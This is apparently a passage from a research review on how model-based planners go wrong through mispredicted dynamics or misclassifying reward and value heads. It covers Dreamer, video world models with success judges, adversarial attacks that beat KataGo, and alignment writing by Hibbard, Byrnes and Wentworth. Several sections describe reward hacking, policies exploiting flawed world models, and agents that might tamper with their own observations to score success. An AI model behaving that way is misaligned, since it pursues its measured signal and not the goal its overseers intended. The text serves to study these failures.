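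Their remedy, reward smoothing, spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before training. In Crafter, this made the head detect rewards more often for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. Policies also improved on the desk task, on rotating a block in a robot hand and on loading rocks into a truck. But in Crafter, two of the three kinds of smoothing made the policy worse despite better detection. Lee and colleagues suggest that these heads, which had to predict future rewards, also predicted more rewards that never came. The detection rate doesn't count these false positives, and training in imagination will steer the policy towards them.

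The proposed cause acts on recorded data, where the head receives encodings of real images. It would therefore produce misclassification, in which the head scores the encoding of a finished job as 0, and a more accurate dynamics model wouldn't fix that.

### Reward error in imagination

*Biased Dreams* found overestimated rewards only in imagined rollouts, which suggests misprediction. The matched-candidate test also suggests misprediction, because DreamerV3 ranked candidates better from realized latents than from predicted ones.

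*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes a simple way to measure the total error in a trained DreamerV3 agent. At each step, the agent imagines the next 16 steps. Once those steps have passed, the program averages the absolute differences between the imagined and received rewards. Part of the difference may come from the actions, because the imagined ones are sampled from the policy and the agent may then take different ones. Using the recorded actions in the imagined sequence would remove that part. Scoring the encodings of the recorded images with the same reward head would then split the rest into misprediction and misclassification.

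In *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a DreamerV3-based agent starts from recorded latents and imagines 15 steps along the actions it really took. Its reward head learns to predict the recorded rewards from the imagined latents, and this extra loss updates only that head. The agents have to reach a series of targets in mazes, and they keep a record of where they last saw each target, which they update as they move. The table shows average returns for three agents that all use this record to choose actions and estimate value, and that differ only in the reward head.

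| Reward head | Memory Maze 9×9 | Memory Maze 13×13 | MiniWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on encodings | 19.12 | 23.37 | 18.09 |
| Trained on encodings and imagined latents | 19.69 | 18.98 | 20.83 |
| The same, with access to the record | 25.20 | 30.37 | 21.83 |

Training on imagined latents helped in MiniWorld, hurt in the larger Memory Maze and had no clear effect in the smaller one. Access to the record helped in both Memory Mazes, but its effect in MiniWorld was uncertain.

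A likely reason is that extra training can make a head more tolerant of imagined latents but can't restore information missing from them. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the predicted rewards clustered around the moments when the agent reached a target. In the smaller Memory Maze, the head without access to the record scored 0.48 for visible targets and 0.15 for remembered targets out of view. With access, it scored 0.68 and 0.59.

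However, the record has to stay current. In another test, the agents' record stopped updating during imagination. Giving this stale record to the reward head lowered the return by 5.1 points in the smaller Memory Maze and by 15.2 in MiniWorld. The head had learned from up-to-date positions on recorded steps, so it could apply a sound rule to a wrong input.

These errors can be hard to find in recorded data. Smolyanskiy and Shock planned with their Lunar Lander model using the cross-entropy method and tested it throughout training. The average return peaked at 153 and later collapsed, even though validation loss and multi-step prediction error kept falling. Other training runs with the same data and settings didn't collapse. None of the 108 statistics they computed from the models and recorded data reliably predicted which runs would collapse.

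### Video models with a separate judge

Some robotics researchers now train policies inside world models that generate video. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The world model takes recent frames and the policy's next actions and generates the frames that should follow. These frames become the policy's next input, and a separate network, the judge, uses them to classify whether the robot has completed the task.

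The judge serves as the head here, and it scores images instead of latent states. Generated and real frames are both made of pixels, so the dynamics model can't use a code that only the judge can decode. Researchers can also test the judge on real recordings without running the world model.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. In a hallucinated success, the generated video shows the gripper grasping an object, but the same actions miss it in reality. If the judge would correctly label both the generated video and a video of the real attempt, the false success is a misprediction. Training then reinforces the actions that produced the false success.

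WoVR has three remedies. The first is a more stable video model. It always receives the first frame of the episode along with the most recent ones, which keeps the scene from drifting, and it trains on slightly noisy frames so that it can handle flaws in its own output. The second starts some imagined sequences from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model generates fewer frames before that point and less error builds up. The third pauses training to collect new trajectories with the improved policy and refits the video model to them.

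Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task and succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time on average. Each method was limited to 2,500 simulator trajectories per suite. WoVR raised average success to 69.5 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies inside a world model, and 44.6 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

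The lead over WMPO doesn't show which error WoVR reduced, because the two methods differ in several ways, so removing one remedy at a time is more informative. On the Spatial and Object suites, the full method raised average success from the starting policy's 50.0 per cent to 82.5 per cent. Success was 79.7 per cent without the late starting points, and 77.5 per cent when all 2,500 trajectories came from the original policy. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on either remedy.

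The training curves are better evidence of misprediction. Before the video model was refit, success in imagination could keep rising while real success lagged behind. The two curves were closer together after the refit, which suggests that the policy had been exploiting faulty video.

Jiang and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they replaced their small image classifier with a large vision-language model that rated progress from 0 to 10. The policy learned faster at first but reached similar final success. The small classifier's labels were therefore probably not the main limit, although both models could mistake a convincing video of a false grasp for a real one.

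### The judge's errors on real video

WoVR needs thousands of trajectories from the tasks it will train on. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAW-Dream, a system meant to work without them. It trains its video model on a broad mix of behaviour from 90 other LIBERO tasks. Qwen3-VL, an off-the-shelf vision-language model, then uses the task description to classify each video as a success or failure. RAW-Dream runs this classification five times and accepts a success only if at least four runs return success.

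Wang and colleagues measured misclassification directly by testing the judge on about 10,000 real trajectories per suite. On Object, 90.6 per cent of the trajectories it accepted were real successes, and it accepted 91.8 per cent of all real successes. On Goal, these figures were only 61.1 and 24.5 per cent.

Comparing the suites helps separate the two errors. If misprediction limits training on Object and misclassification limits it on Goal, a better video model should help much more on Object. The table gives success rates in per cent. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL as the judge with both video models, choosing a larger version for Goal than for Object. The last column needs no judge because the simulator supplied the true rewards.

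| Suite | Before training | Video model without data from the suite | Video model with 500 trajectories from the suite | Simulator with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 46.4 | 47.2 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Goal | 52.2 | 60.2 | 63.4 | 65.2 |

The better video model added 32.6 points on Object but only 3.2 on Goal, although a standard measure of video error fell by more than three quarters in both suites. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains on Goal to the judge, but the Goal tasks may simply be harder to improve on. Even with true rewards and about 2,500 real episodes, the policy reached only 65.2 per cent on Goal (last column). The Object result is clearer, because the judge stayed the same and the gain went from almost nothing to a large one when the video model improved.

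Accuracy on real video also didn't reliably predict how useful a judge was for training in imagination. Robometer, a judge trained on robot data that included LIBERO, did even worse on real Goal videos. Only 27.5 per cent of the trajectories it accepted were successes, and it found 8.9 per cent of all successes. Yet with the video model that had no data from the suite, training with Robometer led to 61.8 per cent success on Goal, compared with 56.8 per cent for Qwen3-VL. With a version of the video model that had seen ten demonstrations, Robometer led to 53.2 per cent success and Qwen3-VL to 58.2 per cent. The differences may partly reflect chance, but two judges can also react differently to flaws that appear only in generated videos.

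A bad judge alone can make training lower a policy's success rate. Wang and colleagues kept the same video model but replaced Qwen3-VL as the judge with a small classifier trained on ten demonstrations per suite. Average success after training was 31.7 per cent with the classifier, compared with 49.4 per cent with Qwen3-VL and 43.4 per cent before training. They conclude that the classifier had learned what expert demonstrations look like and misclassified the less tidy generated videos.

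### Checking an imagined success

RAW-Dream also tries to filter out false successes during training. Its video model starts from random noise, so the same actions can produce different videos. When the judge labels a video a success, the system generates a second one from the same actions with fresh noise. If the judge labels the second video a failure, the first no longer affects training.

Suppose a false success appears in 30 per cent of the videos for one set of actions, and a genuine success appears in 90 per cent of the videos for another. With one video each, the genuine success is three times as likely to pass. With two videos each, both of which must show success, the chances are 9 and 81 per cent, so the genuine success is nine times as likely to pass. Requiring a second success doesn't help if the video model makes the same mistake every time, or if the judge consistently accepts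 a type of failure that the video shows correctly.

The check raised average success from 49.4 to 52.3 per cent with the video model trained without data from the suites, and from 54.5 to 57.1 per cent with the one trained on the demonstrations. The gains were largest on the Long suite, where errors have the most time to build up. This pattern fits misprediction, but a disagreement between the two verdicts doesn't prove it, because the judge's answers are partly random and may differ even when the two videos show the same outcome.

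In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure faults in the generated video without using the judge. They generated videos from recorded actions, compared them with the real recordings and trained a detector to predict the discrepancy. The detector needs no real video during policy training. It gives each eight-frame clip a score H between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the clip's reward by 1 − αH. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a reward of 1 falls to 0.85.

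People labelled 50 generated clips and found 18 hallucinated. The detector separated these from the rest with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. A standard measure of image quality scored only 0.31. Clips that looked better were therefore, if anything, more likely to be hallucinated, so a judge that relied on sharpness and realism would be easy to mislead.

Reducing the rewards of suspect clips had a modest effect on the policy. Average success on three LIBERO suites was 63.7 per cent, compared with 60.9 for a version of WoVR without the refit. Success rose by 8.0 points on Spatial and 2.6 on Object but fell by 2.4 on Goal. With a heavier penalty, success on Goal was 66.2 per cent, 2.2 points higher than without the refit. Chen and colleagues attribute the need for the heavier penalty to more severe hallucination on Goal, whereas Wang and colleagues blamed their judge on the same suite.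 Both explanations could be right, because the two systems use different video models and judges.

The detector measures any visible discrepancy, including some that would never change the judge's verdict. It therefore doesn't measure misprediction in the sense of c(p) − c(z), the change in score that a bad prediction causes.

### Testing a world model without a judge

*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that has no judge. It uses A2World, a pretrained video model whose training data included the four LIBERO suites but not eight other LIBERO tasks. For each demonstration, A2World received the first scene and the expert's actions and generated the rest. One policy then learned to imitate the real demonstrations, and another learned from the generated versions.

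On the eight unfamiliar tasks, the policy trained on real demonstrations succeeded 74.9 per cent of the time and the one trained on generated versions only 19.6 per cent. On the four familiar suites, the two differed by at most 6.5 points, and on Object the policy trained on generated versions did better. No judge took part, so bad labels can't explain the gap. The test is strict in one respect, since a policy trained on generated images may also fail on real ones because of differences in appearance that wouldn't affect a judgement of success.

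Tharwat and colleagues therefore didn't train policies inside A2World on those tasks. They instead trained on CALVIN, another collection of simulated tasks, with a Dreamer-type model that had learned from the robot's undirected play. The policy stayed frozen, and training changed only a small network that selects the noise from which the policy generates its actions. A success classifier supplied the reward. Average success on eight tasks, each trained separately, rose from 63.7 to 79.8 per cent without any practice in the real environment.

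This classifier reads the world model's latent states, so it is less independent than a judge that watches video. It learned from demonstrations and then scored imagined latents, as Dreamer's reward head does. A penalty keeps the actions close to those of the original policy. On the task of switching off a light bulb, cutting the penalty to a tenth of its usual weight led to poor results in the real environment. Tharwat and colleagues list exploitation of the world model and reward hacking as possible causes, among others, but don't decide between them.

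In a simulator, researchers could directly test whether misprediction and misclassification separate. They could take 100 imagined successes, execute the same actions and give the real outcomes to the same classifier. If 60 really succeed and the classifier accepts 5 of the 40 failures, those 5 are misclassifications, because the classifier accepts them even with the real outcome. The other 35 are mispredictions.

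## Go programs that know the rules exactly

A learned dynamics model can always be part of the reason a plan fails. A Go program doesn't need one, because the rules determine the exact board after every move. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, uses the same kind of tree search as MuZero but computes each new position from the rules.

A neural network with a policy head and a value head, like MuZero's, guides KataGo's search. Both heads learn from games KataGo plays against itself, and the value head learns to predict the winner.

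KataGo computes exactly the board that any sequence of moves would produce, so the predicted and realized latents are identical and the misprediction c(p) − c(z) is 0. If C is the result with best play by both sides, the whole error in the value head's score is c(z) − C. KataGo can still be wrong about which moves its opponent will choose, but C doesn't depend on that choice.

### The cyclic attack

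In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling all its liberties.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's policy network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

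The attacker begins by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that a Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with replies that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of a game, often until one move before the capture.

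The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one round of the tree search. It won 82 per cent at one million visits and 72 per cent at 10 million, in samples of 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing better Go.

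Wang and colleagues confirmed that the ring shape matters by changing one or two stones to break the ring. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently. Inside the network, the change was clearest in a few channels of layer 26, which later training on cyclic positions also altered.

### How much search corrects

The value head matters only at the positions where the search stops. If a line of play reaches the capture, the rules remove the ring from the board and the value head no longer needs to evaluate it. The amount of search needed should therefore depend on how many moves the loss takes to appear, and two other attacks support this.

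Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had been set to use. A game ends when both players pass. After KataGo's last move, its value head estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent, but KataGo won only 1.2 per cent of these games.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness, the gift attack. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally take one back, but the recapture is illegal under the superko rule, which bans repeating an earlier board position. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the study, that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The search therefore applies a rule that has no effect on the value head's estimates of these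 positions.

| Attack | When the loss appears | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | As soon as the attacker also passes | 88% at 8 visits, 8% at 16 |
| Gift | After two or three moves | 91% at 512 visits, with a sharp fall above 1,024 |
| Cyclic | After about eight moves, in games won against 10 million visits | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |

The gift attack targeted a later version of KataGo than the other two, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

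More search may also lower the attacker's win rate without improving KataGo's judgement, because KataGo may play moves that the attacker never encountered in training. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues took ten lost games, found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won, and varied only the amount of search. KataGo had played a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight.

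They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits per move. Even with one billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. An attacker trained against longer searches had learned to set deeper traps. If each player has 200 legal moves per turn, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of eight moves, so a billion visits can examine only a tiny fraction of them. The policy head largely determines which sequences the search examines, and the value head scores the positions where they end.

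### Attempts to repair the value head

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from cyclic positions and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The resulting networks almost never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against two of these networks and against two defended networks of their own.

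| Defended network | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training cost, relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Not reported | 78% | 467% |

All the attacks in the table are cyclic. The December 2023 network plays at a superhuman level with only 64 visits, and both of its results come from far longer searches.

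An attacker can beat that network in more than 27 per cent of games. The full version of the study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), reports that the attacker trained against the May 2024 network won 35 per cent of games against the December network at 65,536 visits. A human expert who copied the attacker's method beat the December network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

Each defence worked against the attacks it was meant to stop. After the developer added positions from the attack on the December network to KataGo's training, that attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 per cent to 3 per cent against the May network. The new attacker then won 75 per cent of games with a larger ring. In the third defence, a network and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final network usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last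 attacker, which it had not trained against, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

KataGo's weakness might come from its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step. Such a network might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails when the group closes into a ring. A vision transformer can directly relate distant parts of the board, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to test this explanation. It learned from games against itself until it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. Playing at 65,536 visits, it still lost 78 per cent of games to a newly trained attacker. Even the original attacker, without further training, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

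Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that training by self-play is a likely cause. According to KataGo's developer, ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't transfer to them. The training target may add to the problem. If KataGo plays both sides and neither side attacks a vulnerable ring, the ring survives and the game's result supports the wrong estimate.

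More training didn't remove the weakness either. In the full study, the transformer and a small convolutional network both became more vulnerable to the original attacker as they trained and grew stronger. Their judgement of rings may not have got worse, though. Wang and colleagues suspect that an early version of KataGo escaped many traps only because it played so many unnecessary defensive moves.

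It is unclear whether the latest KataGo networks are less vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The KataGo project announced strong new networks on its website in March and April 2026, but the announcements don't mention these attacks. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

### An opponent found the errors

The original attacker, rather than KataGo's own search, steered games towards these positions, and it needed more than 2,200 GPU-days of training to learn how. KataGo does choose the moves that complete the ring, because it overrates the resulting position, but the opportunity rarely arises in self-play.

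KataGo lost to the attacks less often when it searched longer, because the search replaced some of the value head's estimates with exact consequences. In the learned models that lost solved problems during longer searches, by contrast, the planner's own optimizer found the errors. The attacks show that large evaluation errors can persist despite exact dynamics and extensive search, but not that a planner will find such errors by itself. The attacks' win rates also don't measure how often KataGo misjudges positions in ordinary games, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

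### Whether a value error is a misprediction

It may be wrong to call KataGo's errors misclassifications. Its value head forecasts the result of the moves still to come rather than labelling the present board as good or bad. When it gives a 99 per cent chance of winning to a player whose ring of stones cannot be saved, it has in effect predicted that the ring will survive. That single number is then a misprediction about many future moves.

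This objection is correct for KataGo. Let V(s) be 1 if the player to move in position s can force a win and 0 otherwise, and let T(s, a) be the position after move a. Then

V(s) = max over a of [1 − V(T(s, a))]

because a win for one player is a loss for the other. At the end of the game, the rules give V directly. A program that applied this equation to every line of play until the end would know the correct result of every position without using a value head. So the size of c(z) − C depends on where the search stops.

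The full version of the defence study includes an 11×11 position that White has lost. The vision transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent after 512 visits and 6.5 per cent after 2,048. The error fell although the network and the rules stayed the same. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate at 512 visits was 1.7 per cent.

*KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes the same effect on a larger scale. The books store evaluations of opening moves on a 9x9 board. Further computation moved many evaluations of inferior moves closer to 0 or 100 per cent and changed some others by much more.

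More search can't correct a reward head in this way. A reward head scores an outcome that has already happened, and Go doesn't need a learned one because the rules determine the winner. Suppose system B, which labels glass as diamond, had exact dynamics and unlimited search. It would correctly predict that an action yields glass, but its reward head would score the glass as 1. The search would then pass this wrong score back to the first move, and the action would look perfect.

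A value head that learns from such rewards can contain both kinds of error. Let v be its estimate, R the return that the reward head would really assign to the rest of the plan, and C the plan's true merit. Then

v − C = [v − R] + [R − C]

The first bracket is the forecasting error, which exact search can remove, and the second is the labelling error, which it can't. In Go the labelling error is 0 because the rules define winning. If system B's value head gives the glass-making action a value of 0.9, the forecasting error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the labelling error is 1 − 0 = 1. Exact search would remove the forecasting error and so raise the total error from 0.9 to 1.

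Correcting the second bracket requires better information about what people want. That's possible for diamond, which has a chemical definition. For a goal such as a tidy room or a helpful answer, people who can see the whole outcome may still disagree about it, and no rule decides the answer as the scoring rules do in Go. Errors in KataGo's value head are therefore weak evidence about how often a reward head would misclassify outcomes for such a goal.

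Go programs are better evidence about how hard it is to repair a head with more examples. Go's rules determine the winner of every training game correctly, without human labelling, and KataGo's network still failed on new kinds of ring after training on many others. A person would have to judge each new outcome for a reward head with a human goal, so the head would have to generalize from fewer labels, some of them wrong.

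## Which error should dominate as planners become more capable

The main reason to expect misclassification to become the larger error as planners improve is that a dynamics model can learn from outcomes nobody has judged, while a head for a human goal usually needs somebody to judge them.

Suppose a robot carries out a 16-step plan for making diamond. After each step the camera takes a new picture, and its encoding shows what the dynamics model should have predicted. This gives the dynamics model 16 corrections whether or not the plan works, and the robot can collect more by moving at random. The head gets a correction only if somebody examines the finished object and records whether it is diamond.

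Robot datasets can be just as lopsided. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained dynamics models to predict the outputs of a frozen encoder, using 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions from 23 public datasets. Their planner's head is a fixed formula, the distance to an encoded goal image, so no amount of this data could improve it.

Labels can also be wrong in ways that more labels don't fix. If judges mistake a random tenth of glass lumps for diamond, a head that minimizes squared error will learn to score glass as 0.1, which still ranks it below diamond. But if they mistake every glass lump with a particular cut for diamond, the head will learn to score such glass as 1, and further labels from the same judges will repeat the mistake.

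Games provide a test of this argument. Breakout returns the true reward after every action, so each step that corrects the dynamics model also corrects the reward head. The head may have the easier task, since it predicts one number rather than the thousands that make up a screen. In the games that He and colleagues studied, predicted rewards were nearly correct at the start of a plan and got worse along it, which is what a good head and a weaker dynamics model would produce. The asymmetry is therefore strong for goals that people have to judge, but disappears when the environment reports the true reward at every step.

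Training on reliable rewards doesn't guarantee a reliable reward or value head. DreamerV3's reward head missed most of the rewards for achievements in Crafter, although the game reported them all. KataGo's value head learns from the true winner of every training game, but it still misjudged rings of stones, and KataGo couldn't always save them even with very large search budgets.

Observations are also limited, because each one corrects only the prediction for the action the robot took. A planner may compare thousands of plans and carry out only one, so it never checks most of its predictions against real outcomes.

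### How selection changes the balance

The planner carries out the plan with the highest score. That score can be high because the plan is good, or because of misprediction or misclassification. A simple model shows how much each should contribute to the winning score.

Suppose each plan's score is the sum of its merit, its misprediction and its concept error, and that across the plans in a search these are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.5. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1.5. If a search scores 1,000 independent plans, the highest score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.24 × 1.5 = 4.86.

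Each quantity contributes to that score in proportion to its variance. Misprediction contributes 4.86 × 1/2.25 = 2.16, and concept error contributes 4.86 × 0.25/2.25 = 0.54. The table repeats the calculation for better dynamics models and, in the last row, a better head.

| Standard deviation of misprediction | Standard deviation of concept error | Merit of the chosen plan | Its misprediction | Its concept error |
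|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.90 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Misclassification can become the dominant error while the planner steadily improves. When the standard deviation of misprediction falls from 1 to 0.25, the concept error in the chosen plan grows by about a third, and its share of the total overrating rises from 20 to 80 per cent. The head is unchanged, but with less noise from the dynamics model, the head's mistakes have more influence on which plan is chosen. The chosen plan is still better than before, and even perfect prediction would raise its concept error only to 0.72.

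In this model, more search doesn't change which error dominates. The largest of a million draws lies 4.86 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.24, so merit, misprediction and concept error all grow by half. Their proportions depend only on their variances. The last row shows that concept error doesn't become dominant if the head improves along with the dynamics model.

Rare, large errors change this result. Suppose the dynamics model has the smaller error of 0.25, and the head is right about every plan except one in 1,000, which it overrates by 10. This concept error has a standard deviation of only 0.32, less than in the first three rows. But the chance that a search includes an overrated plan is 10 per cent with 100 plans, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 99 per cent with 5,000. The planner almost always chooses an overrated plan if the search includes one, because ordinary scores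 rarely reach 5. If there is only one, its expected merit is about 0, the same as for a plan picked at random. Searching more plans can then make the choice worse, which never happens with independent normal errors.

The rare mistakes could just as easily come from the dynamics model. On Wall, the task with the faulty position data, the search settled on oversized actions whose effects the model mispredicted. So after a long search, the dominant error may come from the component with the worst rare mistakes, even if that component has a smaller average error.

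*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) makes a related argument against average prediction error as a training target. It proves that the planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. If no score is off by more than D, the chosen plan's merit is at most D below its score, and the best plan's merit is at most D above its score. The chosen plan has the higher score, so its merit is at most 2D below the best plan's. The same bound holds when D includes concept error. Because D is set by the largest error among the plans considered, adding plans to a search can raise it but cannot lower it.

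Correlated errors can hide one another. Suppose misprediction and concept error in the first row had a correlation of −0.5, so that the dynamics model tended to underrate the plans that the head overrates. The chosen plan would then contain 1.84 of misprediction and, on average, no concept error. If the standard deviation of misprediction fell to 0.25 with the same correlation, the chosen plan would contain 0.56 of concept error and no misprediction. The head has not changed, so the better dynamics model has exposed an error that was already there. Something similar may have happened with DINO-WM on Reacher, where it ranked plans better with some of its prediction error remaining than with the real outcomes.

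The correlation could also be positive, for example if both components tend to score unfamiliar plans too high. At +0.5, the two errors in the first row grow to 2.44 and 0.98.

### Why misprediction may keep up

A planner with a better dynamics model can look further ahead, where its predictions are worse. If the dynamics model neither amplifies nor shrinks its errors, Song and Cai's limit on misprediction grows roughly with the square of the plan's length, while their limit on the reward head's own errors grows only linearly.

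In the earlier example of a 16-step plan, the upper limit on error from misprediction was 15 times the limit on error from misclassification. A dynamics model with a tenth of the error lowers that ratio to 1.5, but planning 160 steps ahead raises it to 15.9, which cancels the improvement. The actual errors may grow more slowly than these limits, but a tenfold gain in accuracy does not necessarily make misprediction the smaller problem.

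Capable planners may also propose plans unlike anything in their training data. If a plan makes diamond in a new way, the dynamics model has to predict an unfamiliar process, but the head may only have to recognise an ordinary diamond at the end. If the plan instead produces a new material that looks like diamond, the dynamics model may predict its appearance correctly, but the head may mislabel it.

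Some of the data that improves prediction can also improve the head. Singh's step-count head learned from the order of frames in ordinary recordings, with no human judgements, and on one model it fixed most of the failures on distant goals. Much of the misclassification in goal-image planners concerns how far a state is from the goal. Recordings contain that information, but they don't show whether the goal image captures what the user wants.

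A better encoder can also reduce the number of labels a head needs. A head may need only a few labels to tell glass from diamond if their encodings already differ clearly, but no number of labels will help if the encodings are the same. Better prediction doesn't guarantee an encoding that suits the head, though, since success in Singh's four TwoRoom models followed the quality of their latent distance rather than their prediction error.

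### Goals that refer to a learned model

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, found a version of this problem through theory. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses agents whose utility depends directly on their observations. Such an agent may get the most utility by tampering with those observations, for example by feeding its own camera a picture of success. Hibbard proposes that the agent instead learn a model of its environment and compute utility from the model's state, much as a head scores a latent state.

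In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent normally observes two of them. It earns a point whenever its action matches the third. The agent can overwrite its own observations, but it doesn't, because it would then have less information about the third variable and could expect fewer points. Defining utility this way gives the agent a reason to keep its predictions accurate.

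Designers have to state the goal before the model exists, so they can only describe the variable they mean. The program then has to find something in the learned model that fits the description, which may fit nothing or several things. In the example, the description is "the variable that the agent doesn't observe". For a real agent, Hibbard suggests a goal such as keeping a particular person healthy, with text and images to identify the person.

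Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work. The paper assumes, but doesn't develop, a method for matching these descriptions to the model. If the method picked the wrong variable, the agent would have just as much incentive to reduce its misprediction of that variable, but its utility would give it no incentive to correct the match. This second feedback asymmetry would remain even if labels were easy to obtain.

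Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes LeCun's proposed design for autonomous AI systems, which includes a cost module with two parts. The intrinsic cost computes the system's immediate discomfort, and the critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The system plans so as to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that the system's behaviour can't drift, and suggests that it could include social drives, such as finding human pain unpleasant.

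Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, asks how anyone would build such a drive. Byrnes considers a version in which people label video frames for qualities such as whether nearby humans are happy or in pain. A network learns to reproduce the labels, and engineers then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The frozen network has to label new situations as people would, and the critic has to predict those labels correctly. Failures at these two tasks correspond to the labelling error and the forecasting error in a value head.

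Byrnes illustrates misclassification with a system that enjoys films of happy people. While editing a film, it discovers that certain changes to the texture produce an extremely high score, and it plays the result over and over. It correctly predicts that it will see the film, so the error is entirely misclassification. Misprediction could occur when a system able to invent new technology considers plans unlike any in its past, and the critic wrongly predicts a low cost for one of them.

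A reader replied that LeCun's cost module would receive latent states instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the labelling problem but said that people would then have to label vectors they can't read. Byrnes added that those vectors would change as the world model kept learning, while the intrinsic cost stayed fixed.

The diamond example shows how serious this second problem could be. Suppose the encoder maps glass to 0 and diamond to 1, and the frozen head outputs the number it receives. Further training improves the dynamics model's predictions but also leads the encoder to swap these values. The head now mislabels both materials, so further training has raised misclassification from 0 to 1. DINO-WM and Dreamer 4 avoid this by freezing the encoder. Another reader of Byrnes's essay suggested letting the world model change slowly enough for people and the other modules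 to keep track of it, which would also slow the gains in prediction.

### Whether anyone can supply the right label

Even a careful judge with plenty of time may not know an outcome's true merit. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values depend on things people infer and never observe directly. In one example, an AI system shows a person pictures from several possible worlds, some of which have an ongoing genocide, and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the genocide in worlds whose pictures lack such reports. The system may learn from these rankings to prefer worlds where genocide stays out of the news.

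The labels record the person's estimate of C from limited evidence, and the head learns that estimate. More pictures would help only if they happened to show what matters. Wentworth adds that some values may have no true C. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, no fact about the world determines whether an outcome satisfies that wish.

Prediction and classification can conflict because people define their goals in terms of their own, partly mistaken, picture of the world. A system that adopts this picture may predict badly. If it builds a more accurate one instead, it may have no concept that matches what people value, and reducing misprediction would then make the intended concept harder to find.

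The conflict should be milder for ordinary physical concepts. Wentworth points out that trees form a repeating pattern, so knowing about one tree helps to predict others, and that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise this. Diamond is probably similar. A system that predicts what happens when someone scratches, heats or cuts an object would benefit from representing diamond and glass differently, whatever its goal. For such concepts, better prediction should help the head classify correctly, and the feedback asymmetry should matter less than it does for a goal such as human happiness.

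### Planners that search for their own head's mistakes

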